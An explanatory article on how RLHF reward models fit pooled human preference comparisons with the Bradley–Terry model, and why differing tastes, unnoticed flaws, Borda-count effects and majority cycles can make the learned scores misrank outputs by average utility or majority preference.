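# When pooled human preference data stops revealing true quality

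## What a reward model takes from pooled comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does, instead of a hand-written reward formula. Success in many tasks is hard to define but fairly easy to recognise. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the more helpful one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces the modern method to two groups of researchers who proposed it independently in 2011, well before language models made it famous.

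The standard recipe for language models dates from the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, then trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that gives each output a single score, to predict the rankings. In the last step, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. The score replaces the contractors' judgment in this step, so if their rankings didn't reflect something, the score won't either.

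When a program can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests, developers can train on the check itself. Human preferences are used for tasks that have no such check. In his 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and no answer key settles which poem is better. This is awkward because the best-known argument for pooling people's choices assumes that a right answer exists.

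### How developers collect the choices

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. A developer usually signs a contract with a data vendor (about $500,000 for a smaller one), agrees on detailed written instructions, and receives labels in weekly batches. A worker sees a prompt with two outputs and rates them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have a midpoint for ties, but Anthropic's early eight-point scale had none, so workers had to choose one output. Companies also collect choices from ordinary users during chats and add labels from AI models. Nobody outside the labs knows the proportions of each source for the latest systems.

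Some information is lost before training starts. Developers commonly reduce each worker's graded answer to one bit, chosen or rejected, so a worker who strongly preferred A and one who barely preferred it leave the same record. "Chosen" also means only that the worker preferred one output to the other, and both may be wrong. Developers then combine many people's choices into one dataset of pooled comparisons, which they treat as if one person had made them all.

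The number of comparisons can overstate how much independent evidence a dataset contains. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and one ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the pairs from one ranking were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the researchers shuffled the pairs together as separate items. They had to keep each prompt's pairs in one batch instead.

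### From a win rate to a score

To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that Zermelo introduced in 1929 for what he called "playing strengths" and that Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, a history that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that

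P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The same assumption is easier to use in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the win rate divided by the loss rate. The log-odds of A beating B equal A's score minus B's. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, whose logarithm is about 0.41, so A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. A win rate of 75% gives a gap of about 1.10, 90% gives about 2.20, and 50% gives zero.

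The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the gap between two outputs' scores determines how often one beats the other, which is more restrictive than it may seem. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 0.81, so A must beat C about 69% of the time, even if no one has compared A with C. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, each with its own win rate, and the model describes all of them with nine free parameters. Real win rates may not fit the model. A developer can still compute scores when they don't, but what those scores converge to is a separate question.

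Fitting the scores is a matter of maximum likelihood: the developer looks for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. As Lambert derives it, this amounts to minimising, on average over the dataset, the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is small (0.11) where the model already gave the chosen output a 90% chance of winning, and large (2.30) where the model gave it 10%. For a single pair, if A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B and d is A's score minus B's, the total loss is −60 log σ(d) − 40 log σ(−d). Setting its slope to zero gives σ(d) = 0.6, or d = 0.41 again. The fitted gap for one pair is therefore the log-odds of the observed win rate.

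A real reward model computes scores instead of storing them in a table. To build one, developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss. Because the same parameters score every output, training on a choice about one prompt also changes the scores of similar outputs for other prompts. The model can therefore score text that nobody has judged, and it merges different people's choices even if no two of them saw the same pair.

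The formula does not record who made each choice. This implies that all annotators share one preference mechanism and differ only by chance, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the learned reward function as the utility function of a "mythical user". Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This method keeps the Bradley–Terry link between scores and choices, so it makes the same assumption.

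### Three meanings of "true quality"

Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of a lease, and one of two outputs omits the penalty for leaving early. People who build and study reward models judge which summary is better in at least three ways, and this example shows how those ways differ.

Quality can be a fact about the output, such as correctness. Anyone can check the summaries against the lease, and the result doesn't depend on how many people like the faulty one.

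Quality can also mean average utility, or how much users value an output on average. In Gölz and colleagues' definition, each user assigns every output a utility between 0 and 1, and an output's average utility is its expected utility for a user drawn at random from the population. An accurate summary in dense legal prose might have lower average utility than a readable one with a small error. The ranking can change with the population, even if both texts stay the same.

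Quality could also mean the judgement a person would reach after careful thought. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) uses the term "deliberative reward" for the evaluation the developer wants a judge to apply after taking in everything relevant. A tenant who preferred the readable summary might change their mind on discovering the penalty. But careful people can still disagree, so reflection alone does not settle whose judgement the score should follow.

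Developers have not always been clear about which of these they are after. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, compares two early projects. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", with the contractors as stand-ins for themselves. Anthropic's researchers mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and hoped for some wisdom of the crowd. If the target is a fact, two workers who disagree cannot both be right, so it makes sense to check how often workers agree and to take the majority verdict. But when a developer wants to know what a community prefers, disagreement is part of what is being measured, and Coyne advises keeping the percentage of workers who gave each answer instead of checking for agreement. Coyne also describes a role for annotators in which accuracy hardly comes up, because a representative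 group might have the authority to decide how a system behaves, much as a legislature does.

### Why pooling should work at all

The classic argument for trusting a crowd over its members is Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). In its modern form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), the theorem concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If every member has the same probability of being right, that probability is greater than one half, and the members' errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

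If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, an average of 60.6 vote correctly, and a correct majority needs 51. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is wrong only when the count falls roughly two standard deviations below average. By the binomial distribution, the majority is right about 98% of the time, compared with 75% for eleven such judges. Larger groups do better because of the law of large numbers. The judges behave like repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth, and more tosses make it more likely that the majority matches the bias.

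Pooling magnifies any tendency the judges share, including a tendency to choose the wrong answer. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the wrong answer is better written, a majority of 101 judges is right about 2% of the time.

The theorem supports the direction of a score gap but not its size. The 101 judges above will produce a win rate near 60% and a gap near 0.41. If specialists who are right 90% of the time compare the same two outputs, the gap becomes 2.20. A Bradley–Terry score gap therefore depends on both how much better one output is and how well the judges can tell. Liu and colleagues describe models that try to separate the two by multiplying the score difference by a reliability factor for each annotator.

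Preference data satisfy some of these conditions only on a generous reading. Judges need a shared question with a correct answer, such as "Is this summary accurate?" "Which do you prefer?" is a different question for each person who answers it, and an unusual taste is not a wrong answer. A developer could instead ask which output most people would prefer, and the judges would again be voting on a matter of fact. When judges report their own tastes, pooling their answers is more like running an opinion poll. With a representative sample, the win rate approaches the share of users who would choose A. That share is useful to know, but it doesn't measure average utility, which also depends on how much each person cares.

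Independence is the condition people most easily take for granted, and keeping votes secret does not guarantee it. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that judges who share evidence and habits of thought tend to be right or wrong together. Correlated errors can "erode or reverse" the majority's advantage (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026).

### Noise, and information that is not there

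A reward model can be wrong because the developer has too few comparisons, or because no number of comparisons would have been enough.

Ordinary noise is the problem that more comparisons can fix. If A wins 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the estimated gap of 0.41 has a standard error of about 0.20, so a true gap close to zero is still barely plausible. With 10,000 comparisons and the same win rate, the standard error falls to 0.02. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels even when individual judges are careless or change their minds.

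Comparisons are uninformative about a quality ranking when two possible worlds with different rankings produce the same distribution of labels. With unlimited data, the developer could learn that distribution exactly but still not know which of the two worlds was real. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value, so in this case the ranking is not identified.

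The same win rate can arise from opposite differences in quality, where quality means what careful judgement would find. In one case, answer A is better than answer B by 0.41 and the judges notice the whole difference, so A wins 60% of the time. In the other, B is better by a full point, but the flaw in A is hard to spot, and only a fifth of the difference affects the judges' choices. This moves the log-odds by 0.20 in B's favour. A is also longer, and the judges' preference for longer answers moves the log-odds by 0.61 in A's favour. The net effect is 0.41 in A's favour, so A again wins 60% of the time. Even a million more labels would not distinguish the two cases.

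Xing proves more generally that for any set of observed win rates and any ranking of the outputs, some combination of inattention and built-in leanings reproduces the win rates exactly. The proof places no limits on those leanings, and its practical force depends on this. A developer who has good reason to think that length sways these judges by at most 0.1 can rule out the second world above. Whether labels are informative depends on which possibilities remain open, and ruling some out takes an assumption or a different kind of data.

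For the same reason, an even split can be informative. If the judges share the same taste and miss nothing, a 50% win rate is good evidence that two outputs are equally good. The 60% win rate in the example looks more decisive but doesn't show which output is better.

Agreement rates have the same weakness. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Judges would agree about that often if each independently picked the better output with probability 0.84, if 84% had one taste and 16% the opposite taste and nobody made errors, or if a shared misconception led them to pick the worse output 84% of the time.

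Some failures of identification are harmless. Adding 5 to every score leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level of the scores. OpenAI's researchers shifted theirs so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. Such a shift doesn't change the ranking, which is what the developer wanted.

The harmful failures happen when the conditions that make pooling work don't hold. When users' tastes differ, the same win rates can fit opposite rankings by average utility. They can also fit opposite rankings by factual accuracy or careful judgement if judges miss a difference or share an error. For any of these meanings of quality, judges who can see earlier verdicts may follow them and stop adding evidence of their own.

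## Differing tastes can hide which output is better on average

In this section, the better output is the one with higher average utility. Pooled comparisons can favour the worse output even if a developer's judges miss nothing, never copy one another and honestly report their own tastes.

### What a win rate averages

Suppose each person has their own gap d, the value they place on A minus the value they place on B, and follows the Bradley–Terry model, picking A with probability σ(d). If a developer asks randomly chosen people for one choice each, A's win rate is the average of σ(d) over the population, whereas the average of d determines which output has the higher average utility. The win rate and average utility can favour different outputs because σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0 and 1, rather than a straight line.

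The flattening makes strong preferences count for less. When a person's gap in favor of A grows from 0 (indifference) to 1, their chance of picking A rises from 50% to 73%. When it grows from 3 to 4, the chance rises only from 95% to 98%, because someone who already picks A almost every time has little room to pick it more.

Now suppose 60% of users favour A by 2 units and 40% favour B by 4. The first group picks A 88.1% of the time and the second group 1.8%, so A's win rate is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018, or about 53.6%. The average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so B is better on average even though A wins most comparisons. If the minority favoured B by 40 units, B's average lead would grow from 0.4 to 14.8, but A's win rate would fall only to 52.8%.

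A reward model fitted to this pair would score A about 0.14 higher, since that is the log-odds of a 53.6% win rate. It would learn the same gap if everyone preferred A by 0.14, and in that case the gap would be correct.

| Population | A's win rate | Better on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% favour A by 2, 40% favour B by 4 | 53.6% | B, by 0.40 |
| Everyone favours A by 0.14 | 53.6% | A, by 0.14 |
| 55.9% favour A by 2, 44.1% favour B by 4 | 50% | B, by 0.65 |
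| 55.9% favour B by 2, 44.1% favour A by 4 | 50% | A, by 0.65 |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | Neither |

Even with unlimited comparisons between A and B, the developer could not tell which of the first two populations is real, and so could not tell which output has the higher average utility.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an approximation that shows what is missing. If m is the average gap and V is the variance of the gaps between people, then

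A's win rate ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V,

where σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. When B leads on average, m is negative and σ″(m) is positive, so disagreement raises A's win rate above what the average gap alone would produce. The formula is rough for gaps as large as those in the 60/40 example, where it gives 61%, but it gets the direction right. A developer who knew V could correct for it. Unfortunately, Shirali and colleagues also prove that no M-estimator, a class that covers most practical learning methods, can consistently estimate V from anonymous data. One choice from each of many strangers reveals their average probability of picking A, but not how much that probability varies from person to person.

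### Why no procedure recovers the ranking

If each person always makes the same choice between A and B, A's win rate is the share of people who prefer A. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved an impossibility theorem for that case.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extended it to people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They built two populations in which output b beats output a exactly two thirds of the time. In one, everyone prefers b by 0.69. The other has two equally common types, whose preferences depend on an adjustable constant. With the constant at 1,000, half the people prefer b by 6.9 and half prefer a by 0.69, so b leads by 3.1 on average. Raising the constant can make this lead arbitrarily large while the win rate stays at exactly two thirds. Output b is better on average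 in both populations, but the comparisons don't show by how much.

Shirali and colleagues show that the order is lost too, for any continuous choice curve, not just the Bradley–Terry one. By their Proposition 5.1, no procedure can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons when there are at least two outputs and two types of user. To count as learning, a procedure only has to beat random guessing by some fixed margin ε, given enough comparisons, and the number needed may depend on the outputs' average utilities.

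For two outputs, the proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose that some procedure clears the bar. Take one population in which B leads by 0.4 on average, such as the 60/40 population, and another in which A leads by 0.4. Let n be a number of comparisons that is enough for both.
2. Choose a number γ greater than 1. Shrink the first population to a fraction 1/γ of the whole, multiply the gap of everyone in it by γ, and fill the remaining places with people who are indifferent between A and B.
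3. The average gap is now (1/γ) × γ × (−0.4) + (1 − 1/γ) × 0, which is still −0.4. Since the required number of comparisons depends only on the averages, n must still be enough.
4. Indifferent people choose as if by tossing a coin, so A's win rate lies within 1/(2γ) of one half. At γ = 100, 99% of people are indifferent and the win rate is 50.1%. As γ grows, the n recorded choices become indistinguishable from n tosses of a fair coin.
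5. Given fair coin tosses, then, the procedure must answer "B" with probability at least ½ + ε. The same steps applied to the second population require it to answer "A" with probability at least ½ + ε, given the same coin tosses. The two probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

With k outputs there are k! possible rankings. Given the same coin tosses, the procedure would have to name each ranking with probability above 1/k!, which is again impossible because the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

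The proof relies on a few people with enormous preferences (at γ = 100, one person in a hundred has a gap of 200 or 400 units), which may be unrealistic for a choice between two summaries. If no one's gap exceeds 1 unit, an even split can hide an average lead of at most about 0.02. That maximum rises to 0.13 for a limit of 2 units and 0.68 for a limit of 4. Someone with a gap of 4 units chooses the same output 98% of the time, which is ordinary for a person with a settled taste. The third and fourth populations in the table stay within the 4-unit limit and produce identical data, so any procedure that favours the right output in one will favour the wrong output in the other.

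Comparing more outputs can reveal more about the mix of users. Procaccia and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Zhang and colleagues that a mixture of types becomes identifiable with enough outputs. This is consistent with Proposition 5.1, which rules out any guarantee that depends only on the average utilities. Even if a mixture is identifiable in principle, identifying it can require more comparisons than any such guarantee allows, because a tiny group with very strong preferences barely affects the data.

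### When the problem is mild

σ is nearly linear near zero, so differing tastes barely distort the pooled result when the gaps are small. If every gap in the 60/40 example is divided by ten, 60% favour A by 0.2 and 40% favour B by 0.4. B then leads by 0.04 on average, and A wins 49.04% of comparisons, against 49.00% if everyone had the average gap. The pooled choices therefore correctly favour B. If the gaps grow in the same proportion, the pooled choices switch to A at about 1.3 and 2.6.

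A gap is "small" here if a person shown the same pair repeatedly would often change their answer. At a gap of 0.2, they would pick the output they like less 45% of the time. Disagreement should therefore worry a developer less when it comes mostly from people wavering than when it comes mostly from people who would each give the same answer every time.

Large gaps can also be harmless if tastes are symmetric. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) considers users whose gaps are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for each person whose gap is above average by some amount, another's is below average by the same amount. If the average gap is zero, the two people in each pair pick A with probabilities σ(t) and σ(−t), which sum to 1, so the win rate is exactly one half. Raising the average gap raises everyone's chance of picking A and lifts the win rate above one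 half. The majority of choices therefore always favours the output with higher average utility.

When users' preferences vary symmetrically around the average, pooled comparisons still show which output is better on average, but they can understate its lead. Suppose A leads B by 0.4 units on average, with half the users preferring A by 3.4 and half preferring B by 2.6. A wins 51.8% of comparisons, and the score gap fitted to them would be 0.07 instead of 0.4.

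Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for many outputs. Suppose each output has a common quality, and individual tastes add independent deviations with the same distribution for every output. Then the fitted scores rank the outputs by average utility, except under some unusual distributions. These assumptions might fit readers who differ over how formal an email should be, but they fit poorly when most people find an output slightly convenient and a few find it harmful, because that output's deviations are heavily skewed.

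### When an intense minority loses

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

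In a numerical example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users prefer an output by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The offensive output wins about 56% of comparisons, although it is worse by 0.6 on average. Aouad and colleagues show that this average loss can be arbitrarily large. If 70% of users favour an option by 1 unit, it wins at least 51% of comparisons no matter how strongly the other 30% oppose it.

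Measuring how often this happens with real users is harder, because ordinary preference datasets don't contain the average utilities needed to check. Aouad and colleagues tested this on "digital twins", simulated users calibrated to real people, without assuming symmetric tastes. The standard fit disagreed with the population's true average preferences in 12% of cases, and a method designed for symmetric tastes cut this to 8%. These figures suggest that pooling usually gets the order right in such a population, but they depend on how well the simulation reproduces the strength of people's preferences, which choices record badly.

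### Can anyone compare strengths of preference?

All of these examples assume that one unit of preference means the same for everyone. This is a serious weakness, because someone who picks B 98% of the time might care a great deal about B, or might just read carefully and rarely make mistakes.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) formalize this difficulty in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* using the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of choice. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about which option they prefer and stops when the evidence reaches a threshold. If v is the utility of option A minus that of option B, and b is the threshold, the person picks A with probability σ(2bv). Choices therefore reveal only the product of b and v, so a cautious person with a mild preference for A can pick it just as often as a hasty person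 with a strong one.

This can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose the 40% who favour B have thresholds twice as high as everyone else's. Their gap of 4 then corresponds to a utility difference of only 2 on the majority's scale, and A leads on average by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, even though nobody's choices have changed. Knowing who made each choice wouldn't show which output is better on average, because b and v can't be separated even with a complete record of one person's choices.

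Economists have long argued about this. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting procedure can satisfy all of a few basic efficiency and fairness conditions. Echenique and colleagues recount that d'Aspremont and Gevers showed in 1977 that the theorem stems from treating utilities only as rankings that can't be compared between people, and that some degree of comparability makes averaging possible. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) warns that economists need "unrealistically strong assumptions" to pin down a population's utilities from its choices. It also considers a planner who maximises a quantile of welfare, such as the median, and may prefer a different policy than a planner who maximises the mean.

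Even with a common unit for utility, someone might not want to use the average, because it gives great influence to anyone with extreme utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

Aouad and colleagues defend the average with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Roughly, if every person and the planner obey the rules of expected-utility theory, and the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, then the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from choice data. Adding a constant to all of a person's utilities doesn't change their choices, so they require a target that ranks options the same way whatever constants are added. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum does this, which rules out maximising the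 utility of the worst-off user, for example.

Neither argument establishes a common unit for different people's utilities. Harsanyi's theorem allows doubling all of one person's utilities, which changes the sum. Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights because unequal ones need a strong justification. But weights are equal only relative to some scale, and here the choice model sets that scale.

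A more persuasive reply is that rough comparisons are often enough. In the 60/40 example, B stays ahead unless a unit of the minority's preference is worth less than three quarters of a unit of the majority's. In the example with the offensive output, the minority's units would have to be worth less than about 43% of the majority's to change the result. Hardly anyone would doubt that learning about a grant matters more to a student who can't otherwise afford college than an irrelevant paragraph matters to one who can. Someone can accept these judgements and still think that many closer cases have no answer.

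A developer could instead measure everyone's preferences on a common scale. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking judges how much they would pay for the better output. This assumes that a dollar adds the same utility whatever else a person has, which is doubtful in the Pell Grant case because the students who most need the information have the least money to offer. Other scales are possible, and *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) concludes that several common scales may produce several "equally justifiable" utilitarian rankings. The scale from 0 to 1 that Gölz and colleagues use is also a convention, which treats the full range of each person's utilities as equally important.

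The objection refutes the idea that a better statistical method could recover average utility from the choices alone. Someone first has to choose a unit for comparing people's utilities, and Shirali and colleagues themselves call the choice of how to combine those utilities "inherently a social and policy question". But the pooled win rate isn't a neutral alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when judges really disagree, fitting one reward model already settles trade-offs between them and obscures how. The S-shaped curve assigns weights to people's preferences even if the developer believes they can't be compared.

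### If the majority's choice is the target

A developer could aim for the output most people choose instead of the one with the highest average utility. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) distinguishes between judging a voting rule by the utility it delivers and judging it by principles, such as respect for majorities, that don't require a true ranking. If the standard is respect for majorities, A is the right answer in the 60/40 example and can be identified from the pooled comparisons.

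It is easy to confuse what most people prefer with what is better on average. Dai and Fleisig propose a version of majority-respecting behaviour for reward models, but their formal condition tests whether the average gap is positive. In the 60/40 example, that condition favours B, which most people like less.

If the developer wants to know how randomly chosen users would vote in a new comparison of two outputs, including any wavering in their choices, there is no identification problem for that pair, because the win rate already measures this.

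Part of the problem remains if the target is the output that most people prefer. Suppose 60% of users favour A by 0.5 and 40% favour B by 4. The majority picks A 62% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins 38% of comparisons. The pooled choices favour B, which has the higher average utility, even though most users prefer A. They would look the same if everyone mildly preferred B, so they don't identify the majority's preference either. They do if each person reliably picks the output they prefer, because the win rate then equals the share of people who prefer A.

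A developer who chooses the majority's preference as the target also has to accept the result when a minority has much more at stake. Under this rule, the output that offends 10% of users should win, and so should the chatbot that stops mentioning the Pell Grant. A developer who finds either result unacceptable is already comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences.

With three or more outputs, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if everyone chooses reliably, so there may be no majority ranking to recover. Where one exists, a standard reward model is not guaranteed to reproduce it. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which ranks outputs by how many of these votes they win. The standard fit to individual choices follows a different voting rule.

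## What one reward score learns from people who disagree

With two outputs, a reward model can always match the win rate exactly by adjusting the gap between their scores. With three or more, people who disagree can produce win rates that no set of scores can match. Training still produces scores, but their ranking can contradict what most users prefer, what is better on average, or both. True quality here still means average utility, with the majority's preference as a second standard. The judges are still assumed to notice everything relevant and report their own tastes honestly.

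### The closest scores

Suppose 55% of users rank three outputs A > B > C, 35% rank them B > C > A, and 10% rank them C > B > A. Everyone always picks the output they rank higher. A then beats each of the others 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time.

If A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time, no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three rates. The odds of A beating B are 55/45, or 1.22, and the odds of B beating C are 9. In the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 11, which is 92% of the time instead of 55%.

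According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), win rates fit the model exactly if and only if every output y has a positive strength h(y) such that the odds of y beating z equal h(y)/h(z). The score of y is then the logarithm of h(y), so the log-odds around any loop of outputs must add up to zero. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.20 + 2.20 − 0.20 = 2.20, so the win rates don't fit the model. The mismatch comes from the cyclic component of the log-odds, which is the part that no assignment of single scores can reproduce.

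A developer can guarantee an exact fit by drawing the chosen and rejected outputs independently, say from one model that writes good answers and another that writes bad ones. An output's score is then the logarithm of the probability that the good model writes it divided by the probability that the bad model does. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the scores may fit poorly when people produce the chosen output by editing the rejected one, because the two are then closely related. Even an exact fit is not evidence of quality, because the scores can only be as good as the developer's choice of models.

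When no exact fit exists, training minimises the following sum over all pairs, plus a constant that the scores don't affect:

w × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

Here w is the pair's share of all comparisons, p is the observed win rate, and q is the win rate that the scores imply. The bracketed term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q approximates p and is zero only when p = q. The fit is therefore the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed win rates, with more weight on pairs that judges compare more often.

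If the judges in the example compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores put B 0.36 above A and A 0.80 above C.

| Comparison | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 41% |
| A against C | 55% | 69% |
| B against C | 90% | 76% |

All three fitted rates are off by 14 percentage points, and the first is on the wrong side of 50%. More data will not help, because unlimited data would give the same scores.

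Pukdee and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They took win rates that fit the model and altered them so that no scores fit exactly but the closest-fitting scores stayed the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were at least as close to their target as with the unaltered data. But the win rates they implied were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 with the unaltered data.

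### Why the ranking follows the Borda count

At the best fit, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If an output won more often than its score implied, raising that score would lower the loss, so the fit could still improve.

When judges compare every pair equally often, this determines the ranking. An output with score t has predicted wins proportional to the sum of σ(t − r) over the scores r of all the outputs, if we count its comparison with itself as half a win. That sum rises with t, so an output with more wins must have a higher score. The standard fit therefore ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by the share of their comparisons they win, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023.

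In the example, A wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins (45 + 90)/2 = 67.5%, and C wins 27.5%. B ranks first, although most users prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. Social choice theorists call an output like A, which beats every rival by majority, a Condorcet winner.

Whether putting B first is a mistake depends on the developer's goal. It clearly is if the goal is to respect majorities. It is less clear if the goal is to maximize average utility, since nobody ranks B last and 45% of users rank A last. If everyone values their favourite at 1, their second choice at ½ and their last choice at 0, average utility is 0.675 for B and 0.55 for A, the same as the shares of comparisons they win. But if the 65% who rank B second value it at only 0.05, B's average utility falls to about 0.38 and A is better on average, even though everyone's choices stay the same. As with two outputs, the comparisons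 don't identify average utility.

The Borda count can also make the order of A and B depend on C. B scores higher than A only because it beats C by a wide margin. If the developer drops C from the dataset, A beats B 55 to 45 and gets the higher score, even though neither A, B nor anyone's opinion of them has changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives judges a reason to lie. Suppose that 30% of the population, all of whom like A best, answer truthfully about A but falsely claim to prefer C to B. B then beats C only 60% of the time, its share of wins drops to 52.5%, and A comes first.

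The disagreement can also come from a single person. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention an Anthropic dataset in which judges chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful answer in the other. If a developer pools the two parts, someone who followed both instructions faithfully would look like two people with different tastes.

### Which pairs the judges compare

The link to the Borda count depends on how developers choose the pairs. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the link may not hold when some pairs are compared more often than others. Gölz and colleagues use a more general version of the count, in which a developer draws both outputs independently from the same source and each rival output is weighted by how often it is drawn. They know of no obvious equivalent for other ways of choosing pairs.

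The same population of users can therefore give a different winner if the judges see different pairs:

| Pairs that judges compare | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| All three, equally often | B, A, C |
| A with B, and B with C | A, B, C |
| A with C, and B with C | B, A, C |
| A with B, and A with C | A first, B and C tied |

If the data cover only two of the three pairs, the scores fit them perfectly, and a developer would see no sign of a problem. In the third row, B's score is 2.0 higher than A's, which implies that B would beat A 88% of the time, but A would actually win.

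When judges compare all three pairs, A overtakes B once they compare A with B more than 3.5 times as often as they compare either one with C. Developers usually take the outputs from a language model, so how often each pair is compared depends on how often the model produces each output. If A and B are equally common, A comes first when fewer than one in eight outputs is C.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose between answers from two anonymous language models, and the site ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues find it concerning that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, because this changes the weights in the fit.

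The choice of pairs also affects how quickly a developer can learn the scores. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors. One is the margin, the true gap between two scores, because a small estimation error can reverse a small gap. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link the outputs the developer will later want to rank. In the simplest case, where each output has its own separate score, connectivity is zero if the outputs fall into two groups that judges never compare with each other, and no amount of data can then identify the gap between the groups.

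To test this in practice, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on held-out prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. Models trained on SHP had smaller margins than those trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF (8.8 against 10.8) but over four times the connectivity. They ranked 78% of test pairs correctly, against 74% for HH-RLHF. Training on UltraFeedback itself did best, at 82%. These results suggest that connectivity helps, but four datasets are too few to separate its effect from that of similar subject matter.

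Good connectivity does not fix the misfit described above. In the example, all three pairs are equally common, so the three outputs are as well connected as they can be, but the fitted win rates are still 14 points off.

### Majority cycles

So far, most users have preferred A to B, A to C, and B to C, so there has been a majority ranking to recover, but sometimes none exists. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) illustrates this with the Condorcet paradox. One group ranks three outputs A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. As long as each group contains less than half the population, most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

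With three equal groups, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, and every output wins half of its comparisons. The standard fit gives all three equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair, as it would if nobody had a preference. Leaving out one pair produces a confident ranking, with A first if A and C are never compared and B first if A and B are never compared.

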